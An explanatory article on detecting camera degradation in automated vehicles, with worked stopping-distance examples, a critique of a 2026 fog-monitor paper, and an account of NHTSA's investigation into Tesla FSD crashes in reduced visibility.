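A second camera would face the same fog, so the new sensor should work differently, and radar is the obvious candidate. The robotaxi company Waymo uses 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars per car, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, a Turkish newspaper report from October 2026. Tesla, by contrast, began removing radar in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as explaining that cameras had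 become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio.

Whether a second sensor helps depends partly on how the software combines the two. Suppose the shuttle's camera misses 16% of pedestrians in thick fog and a radar misses 10%, independently of each other. If the shuttle brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses only 1.6%, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either sensor. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the miss rate rises to 24.4%, which is worse than the camera alone. Musk's argument could therefore be right for a radar with many false echoes. Electrek, a news site critical of Tesla's approach, reports in *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that Musk also accepted, in messages to its editor, that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". Musk objected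 that no such radar existed at the time, and Electrek replies that such radars have been available for years.

A maker can find out whether radar improves detection in its own vehicle by replaying the same drives with and without the radar signal and counting misses and false alarms. It should do this before choosing the hardware, because a software update can't add radar to cars already sold.

### Narrowing the operating domain

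Excluding fog from the domain reduces the shuttle's operating hours by perhaps 0.5%, which may be much cheaper than new sensors. The maker still has to test whether the vehicle recognises fog in time and how well it perceives while leaving it.

Limiting speed is less drastic than stopping. *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions, UPLs* (2025), from the enthusiast site Tesla Oracle, describes one driver's video of a drive in heavy rain, in which Tesla's software capped the car's maximum speed and displayed a message about poor road conditions. One video doesn't show how reliably this happens, or whether the cap was low enough.

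In a privately owned car with driver assistance, the driver decides where and when to use the system. After four crashes, NHTSA raised a weakness of this arrangement in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). It appeared to the agency that drivers might not know this decision was theirs. A driver who doesn't know this depends on the car for a warning.

### How degradation detection works

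The simplest monitors measure properties of the image, such as contrast, sharpness or brightness, and warn if a value is too low. Standard image-quality scores compare such statistics with those of undamaged photographs. These scores are quick to calculate, but they measure how good an image looks, not how well a system can detect people in it. A system can still detect everybody in a slightly hazy image that looks poor, while a smear of mud that hides one child barely changes the statistics of the whole image.

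Other monitors compare the outputs of two sensors, or of two separately trained models that share a camera. If the radar picks up an echo 40 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. Such a disagreement is strong evidence of an error, but it requires an object that one sensor or model detects and the other misses. On an empty road in fog, the camera and radar both correctly detect nothing, so the monitor gives no warning until the first pedestrian appears. If fog has weakened both sensors equally, they may both miss the pedestrian, and the monitor will still give no warning.

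The detector's own confidence can also stay high when its output is a guess, as happened with four of the five models in Fauzan and Surya's fog test.

A third approach is to train a separate network to estimate how reliable the image is. Developers can train it on clear images to measure how far a new image differs from them, or on images with many kinds of damage to recognise each kind.

Vehicles on a fixed route could also measure their detection range directly, without waiting for a pedestrian. The shuttle's map could include every street lamp, and the software could check how far away it still detects them. Lamps are easier to detect than people in dark coats, so the tester would have to find out how the detection ranges for lamps and people compare in fog.

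Whatever the method, the result has to reach the rest of the system. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report an "unknown" or degraded status explicitly, so that later software doesn't treat a doubtful output as a fact. A monitor then switches from the learned controller to a simpler one whose behaviour engineers have verified. The simpler controller needs checking too, because if it uses the same camera to find the edge of the road, it will fail in the same fog as the learned one.

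### A camera monitor from 2026

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a small network to recognise 12 kinds of damage in a single image, including fog, glare, motion blur and dirt on the lens. For each kind, it estimates a severity between 0 and 1. The severities are then combined into one health score:

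health = (1 − *s*₁)^*w*₁ × (1 − *s*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (1 − *s*₁₂)^*w*₁₂

Here *s* is the severity of one kind of damage and *w* is a weight that Aher chose according to how dangerous that damage is. Fog has a weight of 1.30 and a blocked lens 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 reduces the score to 0.63 for fog and 0.52 for a blocked lens. Multiplying has an advantage over averaging because one severe problem can pull the score close to zero even if everything else is fine. Aher suggests cautious driving when the score is below 0.9 and a stronger fallback, such as a handover or a stop, when it is below 0.6.

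Aher trained the network on street images with artificial damage, then strengthened each kind of damage in steps of 0.1 and ran a standard object detector, YOLOv8, on the same images. The detector counted as failing when its mean average precision had dropped by a fifth. The monitor counted as warning when the health score fell below 0.8. The gap between the two is the lead:

| Damage | Lead, in units of severity |
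|---|---|
| Compression | 0.9 |
| Snow | 0.7 |
| Fog | 0.5 |
| Blocked lens | 0.5 |
| Rain | 0.3 |
| Low light | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 0.1 |

The average lead was 0.47. Three standard image-quality scores and the detector's own confidence gave no warning before the detector failed. A monitor that measured how far images differed from clear ones had a lead of 0.19.

The result is promising, but much of the lead follows from the formula and the threshold. With a weight of 1.30, the score for fog falls below 0.8 at a severity of 0.16, however well the detector is performing. For compression, a lead of 0.9 means the monitor warned at a severity of 0.1 or less, where the formula gives a health score of at least 0.92. That is above the 0.8 threshold, so the monitor warned too early by its own standard. It also warned in the other five conditions, including glare and sensor noise, where the detector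 never lost a fifth of its score. In a car, those warnings could be needless, but some might be useful, because a detector can start to miss distant pedestrians long before its overall score has dropped by a fifth.

The monitor identified fog, rain and snow in real photographs of bad weather with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, without any training on such photographs, so some of what it learned from artificial weather carries over. However, this test does not show whether the monitor would warn before a detector failed in real fog.

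A lead measured in units of severity also has to be converted to seconds to be useful. If a car at 25 metres per second drives into fog that thickens from nothing to full strength over 500 metres, the thickening takes 20 seconds, and a lead of 0.5 gives 10 seconds of warning. If the same fog thickens over 100 metres, the warning is 2 seconds. A car that leaves a tunnel and faces a low sun may get no warning at all.

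### Why the fog has to trigger the warning

How many seconds a car needs depends on who has to act. Suppose a driver takes three seconds to regain control after an alert and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour, the car needs:

- 25 × 3 = 75 metres before the driver brakes
- 25² ÷ (2 × 5) = 62.5 metres to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 90 kilometres per hour and its driver starts braking 3 seconds after an alert. The car covers 75 metres in those 3 seconds and another 62.5 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 137.5 metres to stop. In clear air, a camera that detects a stopped car 200 metres away leaves plenty of room. If fog cuts the detection range to 80 metres and the system alerts the driver only when it detects the stopped car, 5 metres are left when braking starts, and the driver hits it at about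 86 kilometres per hour.

To prevent the crash, the alert has to come at least 57.5 metres, or 2.3 seconds, before the camera can detect the stopped car. Only the fog can trigger it that early, so the system has to warn as soon as fog reduces its detection range below 137.5 metres, even if the road appears empty. If the monitor takes two seconds to recognise fog, the car travels another 50 metres before the alert.

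Three seconds is also optimistic for a driver who has stopped paying attention. In the experiments mentioned earlier, drivers needed around 35 seconds to regain stable steering.

The vehicle can gain time by acting on its own. If it brakes half a second after detecting the stopped car, it needs 75 metres to stop, just under the 80 available. Better still, it can slow down as soon as it detects fog. At 17 metres per second, or about 61 kilometres per hour, a driver who needs three seconds to take over can still stop within 80 metres. A fallback that first reduces speed and then alerts the driver is therefore safer than an alert alone.

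### Testing the monitor

A tester needs a rule for when the monitor should warn. How foggy an image looks is a poor rule. It is better to use the detector's own results, so that a warning is right if the detector exceeds its permitted miss rate at the stopping distance. The tester then drives into fog, or replays such drives, and records whether and when the monitor warns. These are invented results for the shuttle, with 300 separate drives at each visibility:

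| Visibility | Detector within its limit? | Drives with a warning | Monitor's errors | Slowest 5% of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | Yes | 3 | 3 false alarms | – |
| 150 m | Yes | 36 | 36 false alarms | – |
| 75 m | No | 261 | 39 missed | Over 6 seconds |
| 50 m | No | 297 | 3 missed | Over 2 seconds |

Across the two foggy conditions in which the detector fails, the monitor warned in 93% of drives. But at 75 metres it gave no warning in 13% of drives, and some warnings came only after the shuttle had travelled more than 80 metres. This pattern is likely in practice, because a monitor has most difficulty just beyond the limit, where the image still looks acceptable. The tester should report the slowest warnings as well as the average, since a warning can come too late for the driver to prevent a crash.

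Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms an hour. A camera that records 20 images per second produces 72,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly warns on 1% of clear images would give 720 false alarms in an hour of clear images. Software can require several warnings in a row, which removes most false alarms but delays real ones.

Fog is also rare. If a monitor warns in 95% of foggy minutes and 2% of clear ones, and 0.5% of driving time is foggy, then only 19% of the minutes with a warning are foggy. A driver who gets about four false warnings for every real one will probably start to ignore them, and a shuttle that stops at every warning will lose passengers.

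The monitor and the detector also need to be tested together on the same recordings, because images that make one fail may make the other fail too.

Finally, the tester has to try the fallback, because a shuttle that stops in its lane in fog becomes an obstacle that the driver behind can't see.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. When Tesla moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system through a software update.

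On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the degradation detection system.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes after cars entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including a fatal one and one with a reported injury. At that stage, the alleged defect was that FSD failed to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility.

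By the time the first phase ended on 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes that came to light through Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the detector and the monitor failed in the same crashes.

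Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that its update might have affected three of them if it had been installed. "Affected" could mean an earlier warning or an avoided crash. Even if the update had prevented all three, the other six would still have happened. In March, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The trade publication Just Auto describes this as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. The NHTSA document that opened this phase covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related. It also contains a narrower allegation that the degradation detection system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions of the system.

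On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due on 12 August. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on crash details, driver alerts and false braking. No news of a recall or a closure had appeared by early December.

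### What is alleged and what is established

| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nine crashes in reduced visibility involved FSD, and one was fatal | Crash reports, media reports and Tesla | Established as reports, with causes still under investigation |
| FSD perceives the road with cameras only | NHTSA | Established |
| Warnings were missing or came too late | NHTSA's review of the crashes | A preliminary finding, based largely on unpublished data |
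| The update might have affected three of nine crashes | Tesla | A company estimate |
| The degradation detection system has a safety defect | NHTSA | Alleged |
| Radar would have prevented the crashes | Press commentary | Not established |

The July letter counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the last 15 seconds before it, so the driver may have been in control at the moment of impact. Nine crashes also don't give a crash rate. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for mileage in fog or glare, which is needed to compare FSD with human drivers in those conditions. There may have been more than nine crashes, since Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all of them uniformly.

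The least certain statement in the table has drawn the most attention because of a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla gave the document to NHTSA during the first phase, and NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. Electrek may be right, but it hasn't seen the document, and the title is weak evidence of what engineers found.

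### Tesla's position

Tesla's main defence in other FSD cases is that the driver is responsible. As Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, an article on a separate investigation into traffic violations, the company argues that it has repeatedly told drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. This is a serious argument about a supervised system. But a driver can make up for a failing camera only if they know it is failing or see the danger in time, which is harder when glare or fog affects their eyes as well.

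Tesla's advertising also weakens the argument. NHTSA asked the company whether each of 15 public statements was accurate, including its claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

In April 2025, Tesla also announced a method called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. It presented the method to NHTSA that July but asked the agency to keep the presentation secret, including data from low-visibility situations (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). Outsiders therefore can't check the claim, and a solution for glare would still leave the problems caused by fog and dust. Release notes from November 2025 mention smoother recovery from degraded operation and a new alert for residue build-up (Tessie, *Version 2025.32.8.20*, 2025).

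An update that reaches every car may still not solve the problem. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that Tesla updated about two million cars in December 2023 to reduce misuse of Autopilot, an earlier driver assistance system. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had it.

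### The evidence NHTSA asked for

In its first letter, in 2024, NHTSA made seven requests. It asked for any tests related to the alleged defect but named no measurements. The 2026 letter is much more specific, and much of it resembles a plan for a stress test.

NHTSA wants Tesla to report the maximum distances at which FSD can detect an object and at which it can classify one, in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For conditions that vary in strength, Tesla must give physical parameters such as visibility range or fog density. If it has no such measurements, it can submit comparable test data. If it has neither, it must explain how and why it expects performance to differ from clear conditions.

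For degradation detection, NHTSA asks for a series of time intervals:

- from the moment something obscures the view to the moment the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to the driver's alert
- from the alert to disengagement

An engineer can use these intervals and the detection distances to repeat the calculation above for a real car. For example, if FSD detects a stopped car at 80 metres in a given fog and alerts the driver two seconds after the fog appears, they can calculate the speed at which that is too late.

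NHTSA also asks how many training and test images show fog, glare or dust, and how often two versions of the monitor were right, missed a problem or raised a false alarm. It asks about changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants the studies behind that decision. Drivers may overlook a real warning if the alert is quieter, although false alarms will annoy them less.

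The request is incomplete because a maximum distance describes only a system's best performance, while a safety case depends on the distance at which the system detects nearly everything. The letter also doesn't specify the object, and a camera can detect a lorry much farther away than a child. A maker preparing similar evidence should report the share of pedestrians and vehicles its system detects at each distance and level of visibility.

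The letter shows what a carmaker may have to provide after a crash, but it doesn't create a general duty to run these tests before selling a car, and US standards still require none in fog. Tesla received the request for detection distances more than two and a half years after the pedestrian's death. The public may never see the answers, because Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep the marked parts of its first response permanently confidential.
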